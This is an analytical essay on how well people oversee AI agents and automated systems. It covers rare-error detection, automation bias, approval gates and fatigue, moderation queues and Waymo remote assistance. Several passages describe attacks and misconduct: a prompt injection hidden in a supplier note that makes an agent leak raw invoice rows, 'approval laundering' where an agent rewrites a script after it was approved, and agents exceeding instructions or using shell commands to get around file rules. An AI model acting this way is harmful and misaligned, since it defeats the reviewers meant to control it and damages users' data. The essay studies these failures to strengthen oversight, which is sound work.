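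Detection rates are much worse when targets are extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted only 27% of these items, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

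Game players aren't security staff, and a missed bomb in a game harms nobody. But the result suggests that an overall error rate would hide a problem, because players responded to the frequency of each kind of item separately. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects an AI agent's small mistakes every day may be poor at noticing a kind of mistake that the agent makes only twice a year, which could easily be the most harmful kind.

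Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets during a search. A common explanation is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold, meaning that people inspect less of the image before answering that nothing is there. People also miss some targets because they press "no" out of habit, and they can correct some of these mistakes if they are allowed to change their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to wandering attention instead. They tested 60 people on searches in which the target appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. The explanations may be compatible, because someone whose mind has wandered is also likely to stop looking too soon.

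The effect means that improving a system can make its reviewer less effective. Suppose a developer improves an AI model until it makes one harmful proposal in a thousand instead of one in twenty. There is far less harm in total, but the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the harmful proposals that remain. An organisation that measured its reviewer's detection rate with last year's model shouldn't assume that the rate still holds.

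### Following the system

Complacency and rarity both make people look less, but automation bias can cause errors even when people have the correct information in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), again with a flight simulation. Some of the students had only the gauges to work from, while others also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, and the experimenters had told the students, correctly, that the gauges always were.

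An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. When a good but imperfect aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong recommendation. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

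A person watching a coding agent can make both kinds of error. They may approve a harmful command because the agent described it as a routine clean-up, which is an error of commission, or ignore a suspicious file change because the automated check didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. Adding a warning system can therefore reduce detection of the cases it misses, and an organisation has to weigh that loss against the cases it catches. The students were novices working for a short time, so the exact percentages won't transfer to a bank or a hospital, but even a much smaller gap than the one between 59% and 97% would matter.

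### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a slower process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave a person there to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The person no longer does the job every day, so their skill fades. Yet the failures that require a takeover tend to be unusual ones that need more skill than the routine work did.

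Bainbridge's argument covers judgement as well as manual control. An operator who controls a process by hand learns how it responds, and uses this knowledge to work out what is going wrong. Someone who has only watched automation may never acquire that knowledge. Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information than a person can, an operator checking those decisions in real time can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

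This argument draws on industrial experience and doesn't include a measured rate of decline. The decline would also take time to appear. The first people to supervise a new system have usually done the work themselves, so a trial in the first year will show them at their best. Their replacements may never have done it. A software company whose programmers mostly approve an agent's code could have excellent reviewers now but struggle to find any in ten years.

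The risk from automation depends partly on how much is automated. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014). They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over more stages of a task or does more within a stage. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the system ran normally, but they performed worse when it failed. They also understood the situation less well.

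In the meta-analysis, the drawbacks of automation increased most clearly when a system went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action. This is the boundary between the second and third of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000. An AI agent that proposes a command has crossed it, even if a person must approve the command, but a tool that highlights suspicious transactions and leaves the clerk to decide what to do has not. The meta-analysis pooled a modest number of laboratory studies, so designers can reasonably treat the boundary as a warning, but not as a precise threshold.

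### Do the findings hold for AI reviewers?

Most of this research used gauges, blips and pictures, but a person who checks an AI model's work often has to read a document and decide whether the model understood it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on such a task, with 2,784 participants recruited online.

Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A value for a given year and type of emission appeared above each table, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves so that they could plant errors that AI models really make. They varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three values were either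 all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could also earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

People rejected fewer values when they had to enter a corrected one. They accepted more wrong values, as one would expect if they were saving themselves effort, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement, at 68% against 66%, but did not differ once the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have raised the amount of doubt people needed before they objected. In the terms of the net benefit formula, it reduced both the errors caught and the wrongful overrides. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error and a wrongful override each do, and for a system that can do serious damage it would usually be a bad one.

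The other two manipulations had no clear effect. People who began with three wrong values were no more careful afterwards than those who began with three correct ones. The bonus didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already doing their best on a hard task.

The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the AI had apparently misspelled or invented a number, about 77% of those in which it took a value from the wrong row or column, and 31% of those they could recognize only by understanding the accounting rules. One correct value looked wrong to anybody who didn't know how companies report emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Paying more attention would not have helped much here, because the participants lacked the knowledge to judge what they saw.

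People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Beck and colleagues consider this one of their most important results, but they measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the participants. They also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect accuracy.

The experiment is also limited as a test of the older research. No group worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people perform worse, as the computer aid did in the flight simulation. Errors were also more common than most real reviewers would find them. Four of the seven values that counted towards the results were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%. And reviewing ten tables takes too little time for people to get bored. The results therefore provide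 some evidence about the effects of effort and knowledge, but almost none about the effects of rare errors or long shifts.

The participants were also unfamiliar with the task and had little at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suspect that this matters a great deal in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Among the studies of AI advice they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them a task unlike their real work. The studies that found bias among experts doing their own kind of task found much weaker evidence of it, and the four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

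This partly conflicts with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are as susceptible as anyone else, though a bias can be weaker in experts and still be present. Ziadeh and Knoche also can't separate expertise from motivation, since the experts generally had better reasons to care about the answer than online workers who earn more by finishing quickly. Many of the tasks that produced bias required predicting the future, which is harder to check than a claim about the present. Thirteen studies are too few to separate the effects of expertise, motivation and type of task.

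The mammography result limits how much the survey should reassure an organisation. Expertise may stop a radiologist from accepting bad advice on a case they are examining closely, but they may still miss a rare cancer in the daily queue. An organisation's claim that its reviewers are specialists is good evidence that they will catch subtle errors, but much weaker evidence that they will catch rare ones.

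### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the concept of complacency in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They write, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly. Someone who divides their attention perfectly will look at a reliable machine only occasionally, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove that the person was careless.

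A small calculation shows why. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm when they look, *H* the harm avoided and *c* the cost of looking, a check is worthwhile when

**p × d × H > c**

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, each harmful action would cost €500, and a careful check reveals 80% of them. The expected benefit of a check is 0.001 × 0.8 × €500, or €0.40. If a check takes €1 of the reviewer's time, skipping it makes sense unless the harm would exceed €1,250. For a transfer that could cost a customer €50,000, a check is worth €40, so skipping it is a mistake.

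On this view, calling someone complacent requires evidence that they looked less often than they should have. The best rate is very difficult to define, according to SKYbrary, an online reference for aviation safety. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to calculate it for the flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. In their model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to existing data, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than they should have. But their monitoring improved over time, and complacency ought to make it worse.

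The objection is a good argument against blaming individual reviewers. An investigator who finds that a reviewer missed a harmful action should ask what else the reviewer had to do, and whether anyone could have predicted that this action deserved a closer look. But the objection is a much weaker defence of the role. A clerk who glances at one proposal in ten will miss most of the harmful ones, and this hurts customers even if the clerk's choice was rational.

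The calculation can also give different results for the reviewer and for the people at risk. Checking takes the reviewer's time and can make them miss targets, while most of the harm falls on other people. A clerk with a quota may be right, from their own point of view, to skip checks that the bank's customers would want. The reviewer also has to guess *p* from experience, which may be out of date after a software update, and nothing on the screen will show it.

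### Predicting detection in a particular role

The evidence supports five predictors of how much a reviewer will notice. They differ in how well researchers have established them.

| Predictor | Detection is likely to be lower when | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error rarity | Harmful cases, or one particular kind of them, seldom appear | Strong: laboratory, game and clinical results agree |
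| Competing tasks | The person has other work to do at the same time | Strong in simulators, where removing the other tasks removed the effect |
| Time on task | A watch lasts longer than about 20 minutes | Strong for simple signals, mixed for complex displays |
| Effort to disagree | Rejecting means more work than accepting | Moderate: people object less, but they also make fewer wrongful overrides |
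| Expertise | The reviewer couldn't do the task unaided | Strong for errors that need specialist knowledge, weak as protection against rarity |

Based on the evidence from Beck and colleagues, pay and first impressions don't belong on the list. Scepticism about AI might belong there if other researchers find the same effect in people at work.

The bank can use the predictors to put rough limits on its guess. Only 2% of the proposals that reach its clerk are harmful. The screening specialists, who were highly trained and concentrating on a task they knew well, caught 70% of rare cancers. Without evidence about the clerk, 70% is an optimistic estimate of how many harmful proposals the clerk will catch. If the clerk also answers the telephone, reviews proposals for hours and has to justify each rejection in writing, the bank should assume a much lower rate.

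At a 70% detection rate, with the other links unchanged from the worked example, the approval gate would stop 56% of the harmful actions, or about 11 of the 20. At the example's 25% rate, it stops 4. The bank can't tell from published research where its own clerk falls between those two rates, but the research gives it good reason to find out before relying on the gate.

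## Approval gates: does the click change anything?

Approval gates like the one in the bank example are the most common safeguard on AI agents, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). If the gate works as designed, coverage and timely effect are both close to 100%, and a reviewer who recognises a harmful action can reject it with one click, so the gate's value depends almost entirely on detection.

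### From proposal to execution

An approval gate has four steps, and each can fail. The agent proposes an action, the interface shows the reviewer some information about it, the reviewer decides, and the software runs the action or drops it.

A harmful proposal may never reach the approval gate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Coding tools often apply one set of rules to their built-in file functions and another to shell commands, the text instructions that a computer runs directly. An agent that couldn't read a file with a built-in function could therefore sometimes read it with a shell command. This gap in the rules contributed to 77 of the reports.

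A proposal may also look harmless because the harm lies in earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. Later the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

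At the second step, the prompt may describe the action but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues describe a project that contains a malicious component. The agent asks to run an ordinary build command, which then reads the user's private login key and changes the computer's settings. A programmer could read that prompt carefully and still approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples of even less informative prompts, which ask "Allow this action?" with no context and leave the user to guess.

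At the third step, the reviewer can approve a harmful action or reject a harmless one. At the fourth, the software may run something other than what the reviewer approved. Hossain and colleagues cite research on this problem, called "approval laundering". For example, an agent could rewrite a script after the reviewer had approved it. Their own design ties each approval to the exact action reviewed, and checks again if the details change.

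These failures matter because the damage is often permanent. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, at least some of the loss was permanent. Unlike a later audit, a working gate can prevent such losses.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous command at an approval gate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

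The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, the classifier behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 commands that the check allowed, so adding the testers to the check would have raised its catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat. If the bank's clerk performed like the average tester, they would recognise about 3 of the 20 harmful actions, and only one late in a session.

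The study's testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the project, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall over a session could partly reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts and so account for more of the later ones.

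Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study measures an average and provides little information about individuals. It may be that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. An employer would choose reviewers carefully in the first case and show everyone fewer prompts in the second.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it makes the automatic check and announced in the same article that the check would become the default. The article doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so readers can't calculate the net benefit of their reviews. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, compared with 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic concedes there that the check is arguably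 a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The result is therefore good evidence about people clicking through a long series of prompts, but much weaker evidence about a specialist who sees three proposals a day. An independent team should repeat the study. Even so, the measured catch rate was 13.6%, and the study's bias would have to be very large for the true rate to be one a bank could rely on.

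Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means paying less attention to what one approves after seeing many prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named it as a core weakness of gates. It resembles complacency in the flight simulator because users have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out.

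In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, had stopped reading altogether.

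Three quarters of the respondents, however, said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it only works if the prompt shows what kind of request it is, and the malicious build command doesn't look like any of these.

Fatigue also reduces coverage, because people switch the gate off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Each such click approves future actions that the user hasn't seen. A gate that covered everything at first may cover very little a few months later, while the organisation still describes it as complete in its documents.

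### Why people reject plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. This gap could have several explanations other than that people oversee plans properly and rubber-stamp commands.

One possible explanation is that a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it over any of them. Suppose a user would object to 3% of individual choices, and a plan contains 16 of them. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. This effect could account for the whole gap even if no one reads plans more carefully than prompts.

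Users also see fewer plans than prompts, so they are less likely to tire of reviewing them. Plans are usually easier to judge, because they describe in ordinary language something the user cares about and can compare with what they wanted. They are probably also wrong more often, because an agent has to guess what a short request means. A user may reject a safe plan because they had something else in mind.

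In the tester experiment, people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so the 97% approval rate can't be due only to most commands being harmless. Anthropic's article reports no similar test for plans, which would involve planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users noticed it. Without such a test, the 39% shows that people use plans to steer the agent, but not that they notice harmful steps in them.

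*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that symbol also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted the directory instead. A plan to delete the stray file would have looked reasonable, and a person reviewing only that plan would have had no way to see the error.

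Larger decisions don't reliably protect against fatigue either. A pull request is a bundle of code changes submitted for review, which makes it much bigger than a single command. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

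Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. If the agents did improve, some of the extra approvals were correct, and reviewers may have commented less because better code gave them less to comment on.

### Better prompts

Two experiments in 2026 tested approval gates on everyday office and personal tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

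Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked fewer of the excessive actions, about 40%, and had personally approved most of those that went through. Participants in every group reported a high level of control, so people's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they have. Yan's definition of overreach is strict, though. It includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people approved and many of them may have welcomed.

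Hossain and colleagues varied what the approval prompt showed. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full history reduced it to 32.5%. A fourth design used the same facts but gave their combined consequence in one statement, such as that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

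Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. With only 20 people per design, the last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. But the typical decision took 33 seconds with the fourth design, twice as long as with the short description, and people rejected 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%. If those rates held at the bank, its clerk would catch about 15 harmful actions a week instead of 9, but would also make about 139 wrongful overrides instead of 82.

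They probably wouldn't hold, because harmful requests were far more common in these experiments than at most real gates.

| Experiment | Harmful share of prompts | Harmful actions people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic, permission prompts | One in each session | 13.6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the pattern fits the rare-target effect from baggage screening. An organisation has reason to doubt a detection rate from any trial in which a third or half of the cases were bad.

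### Agents that use a screen

Some agents click and type on web pages as a person would. They meet the same manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, such as a consent box that is already ticked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, tested whether human supervision helps. Each of 22 participants did eight online tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

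In Tang and colleagues' table, people did better as supervisors than when working alone on ten of the 16 dark patterns, the same on four and worse on two, though the paper's text reports improvement on 14. Some gains were large. People avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. But they noticed slightly fewer manipulations as supervisors, because they followed the agent's choices and ignored the rest of the page. They often avoided harm by stopping whenever the agent did something unexpected.

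The comparison is between people with and without an agent, so it doesn't show how much the people added to what the agent could do alone. An earlier phase of the study gives some indication. Operator, working alone, avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, and three of the rates were 50% or lower. The agent asked at good moments, but the supervisors often gave the wrong answer. About 11 people supervised each task, so the individual percentages are rough.

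*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of how people check an agent's finished work. In the first, one participant asked an agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

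Timing can make a gate more pleasant without making it safer. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The agent stopped for confirmation at points during the task set by a mathematical model. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Those are good reasons to use such a gate, but neither result measures how often people caught the agent's mistakes.

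More effort doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find defects either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected results, which would have looked diligent to an inspector, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

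### Lane changes and removals

Some driver-assistance systems propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it, typically with the turn signal. The driver is in a better position than the programmer. They can check the mirrors, which gives them evidence that doesn't come from the system. Declining has little downside, because the car just stays in its lane. The driver also has a reason to be careful, since they would be in any crash.

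But a lane that is clear when the driver confirms may be occupied seconds later when the car moves, so the car needs a last check of its own, like the obstacle check in Motional's vehicles. The gate also covers only lane changes. If the system fails to brake, no prompt appears, and the driver has to notice the failure without help. A driver who has confirmed hundreds of safe lane changes may also stop checking the mirrors, just as a programmer stops reading commands.

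In content moderation, a model may propose to remove a post and wait for a moderator to confirm. The post itself usually contains the evidence the moderator needs, though they may need context to recognise a joke or a quotation. This gate can catch only wrongful removals. If the model wrongly leaves up a threat, it makes no proposal, so the moderator has nothing to review. A platform can reasonably say that the confirmation step protects people who post, but not that it protects people whom harmful posts might hurt.

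The order of information probably matters too. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring bias that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also describes. A moderator who reads a post before seeing the model's "hate speech" label has a better chance of disagreeing for a good reason than one who sees the label first.

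### What makes a gate real

An approval gate works as oversight if the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones using what is on the screen, and can keep doing so at the rate the prompts arrive. The coding prompts in Anthropic's experiment failed that test for most testers, even though every tester could have clicked "no". The reviewer also needs a useful next step after rejecting an action. For example, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person who changes its details before it runs, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. Without that option, people may approve a doubtful action because the work has to continue.

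For most organisations, this means putting fewer actions behind the gate. Suppose the bank's clerk catches 13.6% of harmful actions when approving all 1,000 proposals. If a narrower gate raised the clerk's detection rate to 60%, about the rate in Yan's study, the clerk would catch more harmful actions overall as long as at least 23% of them still went through the gate. The bank would do better still by gating actions it can't undo, such as large transfers, and leaving address changes to an automatic check or a later audit.

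The bank can't rely on the 60% until it has tested the clerk with a few planted bad transfers, because harmful transfers would still be rare and the clerk might approve them as automatically as before.

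## Exception handling: people who see only the hard cases

The bank's narrower approval gate needs a rule that picks out the actions worth a clerk's time, and exception handling depends entirely on such a rule. People review fewer cases, which helps with fatigue, but they can catch errors only in the cases the rule selects.

### How a case reaches a person

Moderation pipelines usually route cases by the classifier's confidence. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes a version in which moderators can also overrule the automated decisions. Other systems use triggers, conditions that someone wrote in advance, such as a user's report or a payment above a certain amount.

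Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 2,000 are harmful. A classifier gives each post a score from 0 to 1. The platform removes posts that score 0.95 or more and leaves up those below 0.40. Posts in between stay up until a moderator decides.

| Score | Posts | Harmful posts | Who decides | Errors if no person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 1,000 | 950 | Software removes the post | 50 harmless posts removed |
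| 0.40 to 0.95 | 3,000 | 600 | Moderator | 600 harmful posts left up |
| Below 0.40 | 96,000 | 450 | Software leaves the post up | 450 harmful posts left up |

Without moderators, the system would make 1,100 errors a day, counting wrongful removals and harmful posts left up alike. The moderators see 600 of them. If *a* is the lower threshold and *b* the upper one, then

**coverage = P(a ≤ score < b, given that the system is wrong) = 600 / 1,100 ≈ 55%**

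Coverage is therefore the share of the system's errors that it flags as doubtful. It made the other 500 errors with high confidence, so they never reach the queue. User reports or appeals may bring some of them back, but even perfect moderators working only from the queue would stop no more than 55% of the errors. If moderators recognise 80% of the harmful posts they see and always act in time, they stop 480, a catch rate of 44%.

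The platform could lower the bottom threshold to 0.20. Suppose this adds 7,000 posts to the queue, 150 of them harmful. Coverage rises to 68%, but the harmful share of the queue falls from 20% to 7.5%. People are worse at spotting rare targets. If detection dropped from 80% to 64%, the moderators would review more than three times as many posts and catch the same 480 harmful ones as before.

Widening the queue also catches few of the errors that the model makes with high confidence. A classifier's score depends on its training examples, so a threat in slang they don't include may score 0.05. Scores are least reliable on unfamiliar material, where a platform most needs human review.

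Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a routing rule that doesn't rely on the model's confidence. They asked 240 crowdworkers to review a model's judgments of comments, then write keyword rules for the kinds of comment on which they trusted it. They measured precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic. On comments like those in the model's training data, the model and rules together were more precise than either alone. When the model had been trained on a different kind of data, the rules still improved its precision, but the keywords alone were more precise than the two together.

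The results support letting people set rules in advance for where a model may act alone. They provide little evidence about missed harm, because Lai and colleagues assumed that moderators would ignore every comment the rules didn't cover.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, sent a request for help at an appropriate time. The details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

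A school bus in Texas had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, which legally required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had gone by, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

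The software had flagged the right case while there was still time to prevent harm, so coverage was not the problem. The car had correctly stopped, and the worker's answer replaced that decision with a wrong one, which makes it a wrongful override. An inspector could cite this case as proof that remote staff affect what the cars do, but influence alone isn't oversight, since here it made the outcome worse.

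The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its report doesn't describe what the worker could see. The wording of the question may have contributed. The question combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. It also leaves out what the car will do with the answer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval prompts, people approved the fewest unsafe requests when the prompt stated the consequence. A worker who read "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus" might have looked again.

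*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies from seven self-driving companies, suggests other explanations, including that the worker had no US driving licence or saw outdated pictures. Neither looks likely from the published facts, because Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and a connection delay of a fraction of a second would matter little when both the car and the bus were standing still.

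All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo's reply includes an example in which the safeguard worked. A worker suggested a route, but the car waited to take it because it had spotted a cyclist about to enter that route.

The car detected the cyclist, so it had its own evidence against the advice. In Austin, the question suggests that the car was unsure about the bus, so it would have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard can work well when advice conflicts with something the sensors detect clearly. It protects much less against wrong answers to questions the software couldn't settle, which are the ones where a person is most useful.

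Waymo says its cars also request more context when they could confidently proceed without it. The safeguard would look worse if the Austin car had already identified, with high confidence, a school bus with active signals, because one word from a person would then have overridden a correct conclusion.

One incident can't establish how often remote workers are wrong. Waymo measures its workers on correctness and handling time, and it immediately withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake. But its reply gives no error rate, and the company treats the incidents in which remote assistance played a part as confidential. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month before the Austin incident, and regulators are now examining whether that fix worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

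### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

A remote worker's correct answer is of little use if the car has to wait too long for it. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo considers its figure a trade secret and says the raw number isn't material to how well its system drives. May Mobility argues that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead.

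The calculation itself is simple:

**workers busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60**

These estimates assume that each request takes a worker one minute. If each of the 3,000 vehicles sends a request every two hours, the requests keep 25 workers busy on average. If each sends one every ten minutes, they keep 300 workers busy. Seventy workers answering without a pause could handle one request per vehicle every 43 minutes.

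One minute is probably too long for a typical request, since Waymo says most exchanges last seconds. At 15 seconds each, the same 70 workers could handle a request from every vehicle about every 11 minutes. Their actual capacity is lower, because each worker can answer only the types of request they are certified for, and some of the 70 belong to a team that deals with collisions and the police. Demand is also lower, because some of the 3,000 vehicles will be parked at any given time.

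Waymo's public figures imply an upper limit on human attention per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, or less than two minutes for each of 400,000 rides, however often the cars request help. The fleet has grown since February. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, so an updated calculation would also need a newer count of workers.

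Waymo says its cars send fewer requests for help per mile than they used to. The cars may be handling more situations correctly, or engineers may have made them less likely to send a request. The staffing figures would look the same in both cases, but coverage would fall in the second. Only data on the errors that cars made without requesting help could distinguish the two.

An average also doesn't show how many workers are needed when many cars need help at once. If cars need help independently and keep 25 workers busy on average, chance alone will rarely push the number needed above 40, but a shared cause can push it far higher.

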